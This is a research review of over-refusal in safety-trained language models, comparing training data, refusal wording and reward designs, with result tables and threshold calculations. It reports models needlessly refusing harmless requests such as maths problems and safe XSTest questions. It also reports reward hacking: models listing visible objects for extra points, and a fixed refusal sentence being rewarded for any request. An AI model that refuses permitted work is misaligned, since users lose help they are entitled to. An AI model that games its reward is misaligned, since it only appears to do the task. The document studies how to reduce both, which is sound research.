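More safety training can cause new over-refusal. After Markasserithodi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training, it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it refused more of XSTest's safe questions than before, especially ones involving fiction and role-play. The disguised harmful requests in its training often used fictional settings. The supervised stage had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but the harmless ones were general requests from Alpaca.

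When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts in reinforcement learning, the model soon earned nearly the full reward, its replies became much shorter, and it began refusing harmless requests too.

The researchers did not first train over-refusal away in either study, so the results don't show whether it comes back more easily the second time. Testing this would require two models that over-refuse at the same low rate, one of which used to over-refuse often. If that model began over-refusing sooner than the other under the same new safety training, its earlier training must have left an effect that ordinary tests had missed.

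### The "learned incapacity" study

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, proposes the term "learned incapacity" for when a model able to do a task in most areas withholds it in sensitive ones, though the term suggests lasting damage. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed the Korean recruitment market in detail but repeatedly declined to assess its own provider, saying it had no access to internal documents. When Lee pointed out the inconsistency, the model agreed that it was obvious.

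The conversation shows that the model applied different standards to its provider and to other companies, but not that it had lost any ability. Lee chose sessions that showed this pattern and deliberately pressed the model by pointing out contradictions. The model's agreement is weak evidence, since chat models often give in to a persistent user. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable, because a model usually can't see its provider's internal documents.

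Lee uses the term as a descriptive metaphor and makes no claims about what caused the behaviour. The metaphor comes from learned helplessness, in which animals given shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks they could avoid. Avoidance is a better comparison, because in safety training the model's response determines its score. Lee also didn't test the model before safety training or try to train the refusals away, so the study can't show that penalties caused the refusals or that they would be hard to remove.

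Lee also suggests that each refusal in a conversation makes the next more likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in seven models by placing up to 20 refusals in the conversation before a legitimate task. With 20 earlier refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 0% to 14.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.6% to 12.8%, but Qwen3-30B's reached only 0.8%.

Refusals can therefore build up in some models without any lasting change. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, and a new conversation would start without the earlier refusals.

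## Which training examples make refusal more selective?

Honig's pigeons treated all line angles alike until their training included a contrast. Safety training usually includes one too, since developers mix refusals with helpful answers to ordinary requests, but those requests may be too unlike the harmful ones to help. Xue and colleagues included about 22,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca in Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning, and the model still refused almost every maths problem afterwards. Researchers have since made models more selective by changing the harmless examples, the wording of the refusals, or the way a model represents requests before it learns to refuse.

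### Contrast examples made from harmful requests

For their remedy, Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 contrast examples. Each paired a stripped request from their distance experiment with a helpful answer.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 as percentages. The last row gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning, Alpaca | Fine-tuning, contrast examples | Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | Reinforcement learning, contrast examples |
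|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Harmless counterparts (JailbreakBench) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
| Hard borderline prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful requests complied with (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

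The contrast examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but they also made the model less safe, especially after reinforcement learning, when it complied with a quarter of the harmful requests. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model becoming less cautious. This was the main reason for the improvement on general requests after fine-tuning, where the *d′* calculated from the Koala and SorryBench rates was only slightly higher with the contrast examples (2.2) than with Alpaca (2.0).

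The model was more selective on the hard borderline prompts after fine-tuning with the contrast examples than with Alpaca. After fine-tuning with Alpaca, it refused the harmless OR-Bench prompts slightly more often than the harmful SorryBench ones. With the contrast examples, it refused 59% of the harmless prompts and 92% of the harmful ones.

In Xue and colleagues' experiments, the treated model usually refused more harmless requests than the untreated one, although they write that their method brings such refusals below the untreated model's level. They report four training runs with five harmless test sets each. Of these 20 comparisons, the treated model refused more often in 16, equally often in two, and less often in two.

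They also tried the level 2 and level 3 rewrites, which are less like the harmful requests, as contrast examples. Refusal of Koala's requests rose from 21% with the original contrast examples to 55% with level 2 and 60% with level 3, which is no better than with Alpaca. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8% to about 4%, but *d′* also fell, from 2.2 to 1.7 with level 2 and 1.5 with level 3. These results are better evidence than the Alpaca comparison that similarity matters, because all three sets of contrast examples came from the same harmful requests.

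It is less obvious why contrast examples about filing cabinets stop a model from refusing maths. The model trained with Alpaca may have learned to answer only requests that look like Alpaca's. The stripped requests are much like the harmful ones in style and subject, so harm is the main difference left for the model to learn.

### Pairs that differ in intent

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion, but still answer factual questions about the same elections. When they trained it only on refusals, it refused 85% of the manipulative requests, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%, although all the harmful requests in its training were political.

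López-Ávila and colleagues used a generator to turn each harmful training request into a harmful paraphrase and a benign request on the same subject. Training on the benign requests kept the model's answer probabilities close to the original model's, instead of giving it a new answer to imitate. They then tested the model on 1,539 pairs made from a separate collection of prompts. Training with pairs of this kind reduced refusals of benign requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. That raises *d′* from 1.8 to 2.9, so most of the gain came from better discrimination between harmful and benign requests.

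Different types of harmless examples reduced different types of over-refusal. The pairs mainly reduced refusals near the political boundary. A set of almost 12,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous mainly reduced refusals of similar requests, and ordinary harmless requests reduced over-refusal more generally. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the sets were not perfectly matched, so the comparison can't show exactly what made each one work.

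The source of the helpful answers also mattered. In a matched comparison, training Qwen3-8B on its own helpful answers instead of those from an outside dataset cut its refusal rate on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. Even helpful outside answers may change how a model usually responds.

### The wording of the refusals

Kim and Kim changed the refusals but not the harmless examples. They fine-tuned four models that had no earlier chat training, using 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. Most refusals in that dataset contain a stock sentence and a reason. Kim and Kim kept both parts, only the stock sentence, or only the reason. They also rewrote the reasons to either name the requested act or refer to it vaguely. For a request about counterfeiting money, the specific reason is that counterfeiting is illegal, and the vague one is that "this kind of behavior"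 is illegal.

The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe questions that each model answered and the percentage of harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct test set that it complied with.

| Model | Safe answered, stock sentence and reason | Safe answered, reason only | Safe answered, reason names the act | Harmful complied with, stock sentence and reason | Harmful complied with, reason only | Harmful complied with, reason names the act |
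|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 71 | 80 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 75 | 83 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44 | 68 | 72 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 65 | 72 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Dropping the stock sentence made every model answer many more safe questions. Safety on MaliciousInstruct fell by zero to six percentage points, or by two to eight when the reason named the act. On four sets that included disguised harmful requests, models trained only on reasons complied about as often as models trained on both parts (20% and 21% on average for Llama). Kim and Kim didn't report results on those four sets for the models whose reasons named the act.

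The length of the answers doesn't explain the gain. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the stock sentence, the resulting models still answered far more safe questions than models trained on the stock sentence alone. The ranking also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Kim and Kim argue that training on a fixed refusal sentence teaches a model to react to surface cues, such as an alarming word. To test this, they blanked out one word of a prompt at a time, measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed, and sorted the influential words by hand. When Llama was trained with the fixed sentence, the influential word merely sounded risky in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts and carried the meaning of the request in seven. When it was trained only on reasons, the influential word carried the meaning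 in 78.

A second experiment deliberately tied refusals to particular words. Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The other answers still gave only reasons. Llama then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its answers to questions about drugs and killing hardly changed. The result for "money" is weaker, because the rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen, a difference of three questions out of 50.

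A polite opening can also cause over-refusal. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of XSTest's safe questions. The phrase lowered Llama's rate by 27 points, compared with 32 for the stock refusal, but lowered Qwen's by only 11, compared with 28. The ordinary Alpaca answers didn't begin this way, so the phrase could have signaled that a cautionary answer was coming. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised Llama's rate from 39% to 55%, but made no difference to Gemma. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the answer raised Llama's rate to 60%.

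These results fit the earlier explanation based on shared parameters. A reason that names the act starts differently for each request, so the model learns less of a common refusal habit that could spread to other requests.

### Answers for requests with two readings

Many requests have both an innocent and a dangerous reading, so a choice between answering and refusing suits them badly. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 16,000 such requests in 44 categories. One language model wrote requests that sounded harmful but were meant to be harmless, using people, objects and ideas from existing harmful prompts. A second model judged whether each request was unsafe, and the first revised the request in response. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check found it harmless.

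Each training answer first distinguishes the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one, then answers the safe reading in detail, explains the risks of the unsafe one, and closes with a summary and a caution. This trains the model to identify the possible meanings of a request, whereas Xue and colleagues' examples train it to treat certain requests as acceptable.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones. On FalseReject's own test set, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 57% to 99%, and on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 45% to 65%. Its safety scores on four harmful test sets stayed the same or rose slightly, as did its scores on general knowledge and maths. In three smaller models and Qwen2.5-7B, the gains on FalseReject were similar. (The paper gives identical OR-Bench figures for two of the small models, which looks like a copying error.)

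The score counts a safe partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that met every sensitive request with the four-part answer could do very well on both without distinguishing between them. Microsoft's Phi-4 models, for example, scored 30 to 40 points higher when partial answers counted than when only full ones did. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't report full answers separately for the models they trained. Kim and Kim's stricter judge would have classed some of the hedged answers as refusals, because it penalises answers that dwell on risks the question didn't raise.

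Llama-3-8B, trained to reason at length using only general reasoning examples, handled just 17% of one set of harmful requests safely. With FalseReject examples added to its training data, it handled the whole set safely. This is surprising because every added request was meant to be harmless. The model must have learned its caution from the part of each answer that explains the unsafe reading of the request. Examples that show when not to refuse can therefore also teach a model when to be careful, provided that the answers explain the difference between safe and unsafe readings.

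### Separating requests before refusal training

Lu and colleagues' extra training stage uses no answers at all. It takes 250 safe XSTest questions and 500 harmful prompts and changes how the model represents them in a middle layer. For each pair of prompts, it measures the cosine similarity *s* of their internal activity. Training draws two prompts from the same group together and pushes a harmful and a harmless one apart, with weights

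$$w_{\text{same}} = \max(0,\ 0.75 - s), \qquad w_{\text{mixed}} = \max(0,\ s - 0.25)$$

A pair of harmful and harmless prompts with a similarity of 0.85 gets a weight of 0.6, a pair at 0.35 gets 0.1, and pairs below 0.25 get no weight. This concentrates training on the prompts that the model confuses most. The later layers stay fixed during this stage, which takes under a minute of computing time and is followed by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

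The models might have improved only because they had seen more benign questions that resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues checked this by training another copy of each model on the same XSTest questions as ordinary contrast examples, with helpful answers. The table compares the three versions. The last row shows how often a judge model preferred each version's answers to the standard version's, so 50% means equal quality.

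| | Qwen2.5-7B, standard | Qwen2.5-7B, contrast examples | Qwen2.5-7B, extra stage | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, contrast examples | Llama-3-8B, extra stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XSTest answered | 66% | 74% | 93% | 79% | 84% | 93% |
| OR-Bench answered | 34% | 53% | 71% | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| PHTest answered | 80% | 83% | 91% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Harmful prompts handled safely | 95% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
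| Answers preferred | 50.0% | 49.9% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.7% | 46.0% |

The extra stage clearly did more than the contrast examples. Even when XSTest questions had been in its training data with helpful answers, Qwen answered only 74% of them. By contrast, a similar number of examples had a large effect in Xue and colleagues' study. This may be because Xue and colleagues made their examples from the harmful training requests and used no other harmless data, whereas Lu and colleagues mixed 250 unrelated questions into 21,000 other examples.

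The extra stage lowers general quality. The judge preferred the standard model's answers slightly more often, and Llama's score on one science test fell from 45% to 39%. Longer training makes this worse. When Lu and colleagues ran the stage on a smaller Qwen model for five passes instead of three, the share of comparisons its answers won fell from 51.8% to 44.3%.

The model could also learn to separate safe questions from harmful prompts by style alone, because the safe questions are short and handwritten by researchers, while the harmful prompts come from a different dataset of conversations. The gains on OR-Bench and PHTest, whose prompts came from automated generators, suggest that it learned more than style. Matched pairs like those of López-Ávila and colleagues would remove most of the doubt.

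### How far the gains reach

Three of the studies tested a version of Llama-3-8B on the same hard OR-Bench prompts, which allows a rough comparison of their methods on prompts outside the training set.

| Study | Change to training | OR-Bench prompts refused, before and after the change | Harmful requests handled unsafely, before and after the change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Xue and colleagues | Contrast examples replace Alpaca | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
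| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | FalseReject examples added | 55.4% → 35.3% | 5.3% → 4.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Extra stage added | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the three models started with very different refusal rates and the studies counted refusals differently. Each method reduced over-refusal on prompts outside its training data, but none eliminated it.

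How much a method helps on other test sets seems to depend on what its training examples have in common. FalseReject improved Llama's score by 41 points on its own test set but by 20 on OR-Bench, which wasn't entirely new to the model because Zhang, Xu and colleagues had drawn some of their raw material from it. Xue and colleagues' examples almost eliminated refusals of maths and database queries, but left Llama still refusing more than half of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench and Qwen refusing 75%.

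Kim and Kim's training data included no harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, so their improvement on XSTest can't come from practice with similar questions. They also saw an improvement on a second set of safe questions. Without any training, Llama answered 81% of XSTest's safe questions when its prompt included two example refusals consisting only of reasons, and 52% when those refusals included stock sentences. This approach changes the refusals, while contrast examples change the harmless data, so a developer could use both, but none of these studies tested the combination.

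### Missing and mislabelled examples

When a model generates its own training examples, the harmless requests it refuses most often are the most likely to drop out of the data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects contrast examples from harmless requests that look like attempts to trick a model, for instance because they open with a role-play. The model writes four answers to each request, and a classifier discards the refusals. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If those refusals were spread randomly, about one request in 1,000 would have received four refusals, but 9% of the requests yielded no usable answer. The model probably refuses these requests almost every time, so the method loses the contrast examples it needs most.

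After one attempt per request, López-Ávila and colleagues had no usable refusal for 19.9% of their harmful requests. They retried with progressively stronger instructions to refuse, which reduced that share to 0.2%. A developer could retry in the same way to get helpful answers.

Mislabelling a contrast example can do more damage than leaving it out. If the example is actually harmful, training teaches the model to help with it and with similar requests, so the more effective contrast examples are, the more harm a mislabelled one can do. In the earlier distance illustration, a contrast example at 1 also makes the model answer a request at 1.5, which it would otherwise refuse.

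Some of Xue and colleagues' stripped requests may still have been harmful. Their procedure resembles the one in Neuwinger and colleagues' study, where safety experts accepted only 65% of the benign labels. If the rate were similar here, experts would dispute about 87 of the 248 examples. Such examples could have caused some of the extra compliance with harmful requests, but we can't tell from the study.

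The methods differ in how much damage a mislabelled request can do. If a harmful request is mislabelled as harmless, training on a plain helpful answer directly teaches the model to comply with it. FalseReject's four-part answers should do less damage because they withhold help with the dangerous reading. This is useful because human annotators checked only its test set. In Lu and colleagues' extra stage, a mislabelled prompt has no answer attached, but it would still move similar harmful prompts closer to the harmless group, so later refusal training would affect them less.

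The opposite error, labelling a harmless request as harmful, makes over-refusal worse. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) shows how this could happen systematically. In its method, a language model records facts about each request, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and fixed rules determine which of two answers training should prefer. If the topic is sensitive and the request asks how to do something, the rules class a refusal as justified and an informative answer as harmful. A harmless question about how to store cleaning chemicals safely could meet both conditions.

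A model trained with DPO on 465 of these preference pairs refused 40.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 85.0% of the toxic ones. Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure how much wrong labels affected these rates. But their method stores every fact behind a label, so a developer who finds a mistake can trace it to a misread request or a bad rule and recalculate the labels without running the model again.

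Kim and Kim's training data contain a small example of the same error. One request is about the consequences of putting a fork in a microwave for five minutes, which is a reasonable safety question. The original answer apologises, declines to give instructions and then explains that the metal can cause sparks, burns or a fire. Training on that answer teaches the model to refuse a harmless question, but removing the stock refusal leaves the correct answer. Part of the benefit of dropping stock refusals may therefore come from repairing examples that should never have been refusals.

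## Which rewards make refusal more selective?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns to answer harmless requests only if answering scores higher than refusing. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested a reward under which answering an ambiguous request scores no higher than refusing it. They trained Qwen3-VL, which reads both images and text, on questions about pictures. They identified refusals by searching each reply for stock phrases, and the score for answering or refusing depended on the request's label.

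| Request | Refusal, first reward | Answer, first reward | Refusal, revised reward | Answer, revised reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Under the first reward, refusing a risky request scores 6 points more than answering it, and answering a harmless request scores 3 points more than refusing it. The refusal threshold is therefore 3/(3 + 6), or one third. Ambiguous requests have no threshold because refusing them always scores 1.5 points more than answering them.

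A length penalty makes the first reward favor refusal more than the table shows. Every reply loses 0.01 points per word, so a 150-word answer loses 1.5 points and a ten-word refusal loses 0.1. At those lengths, the advantage of answering a harmless request shrinks from 3 points to 1.6, and the advantage of refusing a risky one grows from 6 to 7.4. The threshold for refusing therefore falls to about 18%.

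These thresholds describe the reward better than they predict the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues trained with GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation and so evens out large and small gaps between replies. Refusal still scores higher on ambiguous requests after this division, so those requests push the model towards refusal whatever the size of the gap.

### What the models learned

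Yao and colleagues used a much larger model to flag replies for needless refusals, stock refusals, excessive caution, and generic or irrelevant answers, so their measure is broader than over-refusal. The table shows the percentage of replies flagged when training and testing used only clearly risky and clearly harmless requests.

| Model size (parameters) | First reward | Revised reward | Revised reward plus points for visual detail |
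|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models did better under every reward, but size didn't make up for a bad reward. The largest model's replies were worse than before reinforcement learning for 54.9% of requests with the first reward and 26.4% with the revised reward.

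The new refusal scores explain little of this improvement. They move the threshold only from 33% to 36%, and the lower score for refusing ambiguous requests had no effect here because training included none. The revised reward also halves all the refusal scores and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer:

$$3\sqrt{\text{share of the reference answer's words that the reply contains}}$$

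A reply that contains a quarter of those words gets 1.5 points, more than the 1.25 points that the halved scores give for answering a harmless request instead of refusing it. A stock refusal shares few words with a description of a picture, so word matching probably caused most of the improvement. The judge also saw the reference answers, so some of the improvement may only mean that the replies resembled them more.

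The last column of the table shows that an extra reward can backfire. Models earned additional points for mentioning things visible in the picture, which they could do by listing objects without using them to answer the question. The share of flagged replies rose by two to three percentage points at every model size.

In a separate stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points whatever the request, and most other replies lost a point. The judge flagged 48–53% of replies after training with GRPO and 67–68% after training with RLOO. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues think this division weakened the effect of the extreme score. It may therefore limit the damage from a badly chosen reward, even though it also erases a developer's intended threshold.

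### From refusing correctly to answering safely

OpenAI had already tried to make safety rewards more precise with its 2024 rule-based rewards, which split a content policy into clauses and score replies against them. This gives more detailed feedback than a single verdict. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to reason about the written policy. A model first receives requests with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes unsafe examples, and supervised fine-tuning uses the rest without the policy text, so the trained model has to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse.

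That decision can depend too much on wording. In Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, o3 fully answers a neutrally worded technical question about setting off a firework material from a distance. It refuses a more suspicious-sounding question that asks for the same information. The OpenAI researchers' alternative, safe-completions, scores the answer instead of classifying the request:

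$$r = h \times s$$

Here *s* is a safety score from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between, and *h* is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 therefore gets a reward of only 0.1, even though it is perfectly safe. A detailed answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.5 gets 0.45, and a safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets 0.6.

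The formula also implies a threshold. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a probability *p* of counting as a severe violation, while a safe alternative has a helpfulness of *a*. The full answer has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, so the alternative is better when

$$p > 1-a$$

If the only alternative is a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1, the model should give the full answer unless a violation is more than 90% likely. With a good alternative that has a helpfulness of 0.7, that threshold falls to 30%. Because the reward never falls below zero, the model's caution depends on how good the alternative is rather than on a heavy penalty.

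Generous credit for alternatives could also bring over-refusal back. If a model declined a harmless request but still earned 0.7 for helpful suggestions, it would score only 0.3 points less than if it had answered fully. To prevent this, the helpfulness scorer has to detect when a full answer would have been safe.

Along with the reward, OpenAI changed the supervised fine-tuning examples to show three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. It also changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse a user who states a harmful aim.

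### Safe-completions against refusal training

For a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Each model answered four times each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A grading model classified the intent behind each prompt, judged whether each reply was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

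The table shows how safe-completions changed the results relative to refusal training. "Dual-use" requests looked legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose.

| Intent | Safety, controlled | Helpfulness, controlled | Safety, released models | Helpfulness, released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
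| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Substantially higher |

Benign prompts are the most direct test of over-refusal, and helpfulness on them rose only slightly in the controlled comparison. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where the model offered safe alternatives and warnings instead of bare refusals. That makes justified refusals more useful without making them rarer. Some of those prompts may have been less harmful than their label suggests, because the grading model tended to classify arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

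The clearest evidence for greater selectivity comes from a test on 620 biology prompts, which included harmless ones that seemed related to biological weapons. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completions model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one, and its safe replies scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues don't report how much of that gain came from the harmless prompts.

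Human reviewers broadly agreed with the grading model. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completions model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completions model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

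Unsafe replies also tended to be less dangerous. The grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to the biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two released models differ in architecture, data and general ability, so this difference can't all be attributed to the reward. Even in the controlled comparison, the fine-tuning examples changed along with the reward, and either could have produced the gains.

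### Rewards for answering sensitive requests

Another approach uses different rewards for harmful and harmless requests. Kim and colleagues used it in their 2025 method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). For a harmful request, a moderation tool scores the answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if every score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest score. The tool scores only the answer, so a refusal, a blank reply and an irrelevant remark could all get a reward of 1.

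For a harmless request, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task, again from 0 to 1. Half of the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, and half came from the easier part of OR-Bench. If both scores used their full range, wrongly refusing and wrongly complying would each lose one point, and the threshold would be one half.

Kim and colleagues then varied the share of harmful requests in training from 10% to 90%. A higher share made the model safer but made it refuse more of XSTest's safe questions. The share had little effect on models trained on fixed answers, through supervised fine-tuning or a version of DPO. With the same rewards, a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering balanced safety and over-refusal better than one that answered immediately.

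TARS also seemed to help the model distinguish harmful requests from safe ones internally. Kim and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on XSTest's safe questions with its activity on harmful requests disguised by an automated attack. TARS separated the two groups more widely than the other training methods did. However, the attack adds odd strings of characters to a request, so the model could have separated the groups partly by style.

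Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, modelled their reward on OpenAI's rule-based rewards. Their models can look up safety rules in a separate document of 107 rules in 21 categories, or answer without it. The models first learned to imitate about 3,500 examples, then went through reinforcement learning with roughly five sensitive but harmless requests for every two harmful ones.

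A safe reply to a harmful request earns 1.5 points and an unsafe one earns none. On a sensitive but harmless request, a safe reply earns 0.5 points and complying earns 1 more, so a refusal earns 0.5 and a safe, helpful answer earns 1.5. These rewards give a threshold of 40%. An answer that complied but failed the safety check would still earn 1 point, twice as much as a refusal, so mislabelled harmful requests would be a problem here too.

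The next table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3, as percentages. The last column is the average for the study's four other sets of harmless requests.

| Model | Stage | Harmful requests handled safely | OR-Bench prompts refused | Other harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 65.7 | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| | After imitation | 96.0 | 47.2 | 8.6 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
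| 8 billion parameters | Original | 68.9 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| | After imitation | 97.2 | 43.8 | 7.8 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 14 billion parameters | Original | 73.8 | 15.6 | 3.5 |
| | After imitation | 97.6 | 48.6 | 9.1 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

Imitation made the models much safer but increased over-refusal, and reinforcement learning then reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe. The reduction was largest on OR-Bench, the source of the sensitive training requests. On the other sets, the finished models still refused more than the originals but were more selective. For the smallest model, *d′* on those sets rose from about 2.3 to 3.1 after imitation and 3.8 after reinforcement learning, if every safe reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal.

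These figures may overstate the method's performance, because models from the Qwen3-Guard family both supplied the training reward and graded the tests. A model could have learned the particular criteria these judges use to classify an answer as safe or compliant.

Wang and colleagues also introduced a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to the rarer choice in each group of answers, whether that is looking up the rules or not looking them up. The variant did not cause the drop in over-refusal. With the same reward, the smallest model refused 4.4% of harmless requests on average after ordinary GRPO and 6.0% after the new variant, and safety was about the same. The variant scored higher on general reasoning, at 79.1% compared with 76.5% for ordinary GRPO.

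### Separate scores for reasoning and answers

TARS gives one score to everything the model writes, and that score depends mostly on the final answer. Kim and Kumar object that a model can earn it with reasoning that merely justifies a decision already made. Their 2026 method, SEAR, scores the reasoning and the final answer separately on harmful requests. The reasoning scores higher if it explores a dangerous interpretation of the request, and the final answer scores higher if it is safe. On harmless requests, one helpfulness score covers both. Kim and Kumar expect a model that has considered the dangerous interpretation to judge better whether it applies.

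One measure combines resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests, with 1 as a perfect score. A SEAR model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.930. A model trained from the same starting point on the same data, but rewarded only for its answers, scored 0.892, and a TARS model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The measure is a quadratic mean, so uneven results score slightly higher than even ones with the same average. Scores of 1 and 0.8 would give 0.906, while 0.9 on both would give 0.9. A higher combined score therefore doesn't by itself prove that over-refusal fell.

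An earlier version of the method added the scores for reasoning and answer together and applied the total to the whole output. The harmful content in the reasoning kept growing, appeared on harmless requests too, and made the answers to them less helpful. Separate scores controlled the problem, but training with opposing goals can still swing back and forth, so Kim and Kumar averaged the parameters of four training runs to get a more stable model. A product that showed users the model's reasoning could also expose harmful material even when the final answer was safe.

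### How large should the penalty for over-refusal be?

Most of these rewards penalize over-refusal only indirectly, by giving a helpful answer more points. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, include an explicit penalty. Their model answers questions about images and can ask the user a question when the request is ambiguous. The reward is

$$R = S - 0.3\,O + 0.2\,H + 0.05\,E$$

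where *S* is 1 for a safe final answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and *O* is 1 if the model refused a harmless request. *H* measures helpfulness from 0 to 1, and *E* is higher when the model asks fewer questions.

Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request gets the full helpfulness score, other replies get none, and the number of questions stays the same. A needless refusal then loses 0.5 points and an unsafe answer loses 1, so the refusal threshold is one third. Without the over-refusal penalty, the threshold would be one sixth.

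The results were consistent with this prediction. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless image requests that look unsafe, the full model refused 19.7%, while a version trained without the penalty refused 33.5% and was slightly less safe. The original model refused 24.6% before this training. A moderate penalty therefore reduced over-refusal with no apparent loss of safety.

Being able to ask questions mattered about as much. A version that kept the penalty but couldn't ask questions refused 35.2% of the MOSSBench requests. A penalty discourages refusal, but a model that can't tell what the user intends also needs a better option than guessing.

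Cai and colleagues report that in early experiments with a much larger penalty, which made the weights for safety and over-refusal nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. They give no data, so it is hard to say how close to equal the weights were or whether a smaller learning rate would have helped. Under the same assumptions as before, equal weights would put the threshold at about 55%, which is not absurd in itself, so the instability may have come from how the model learned rather than from the policy that the reward favoured.

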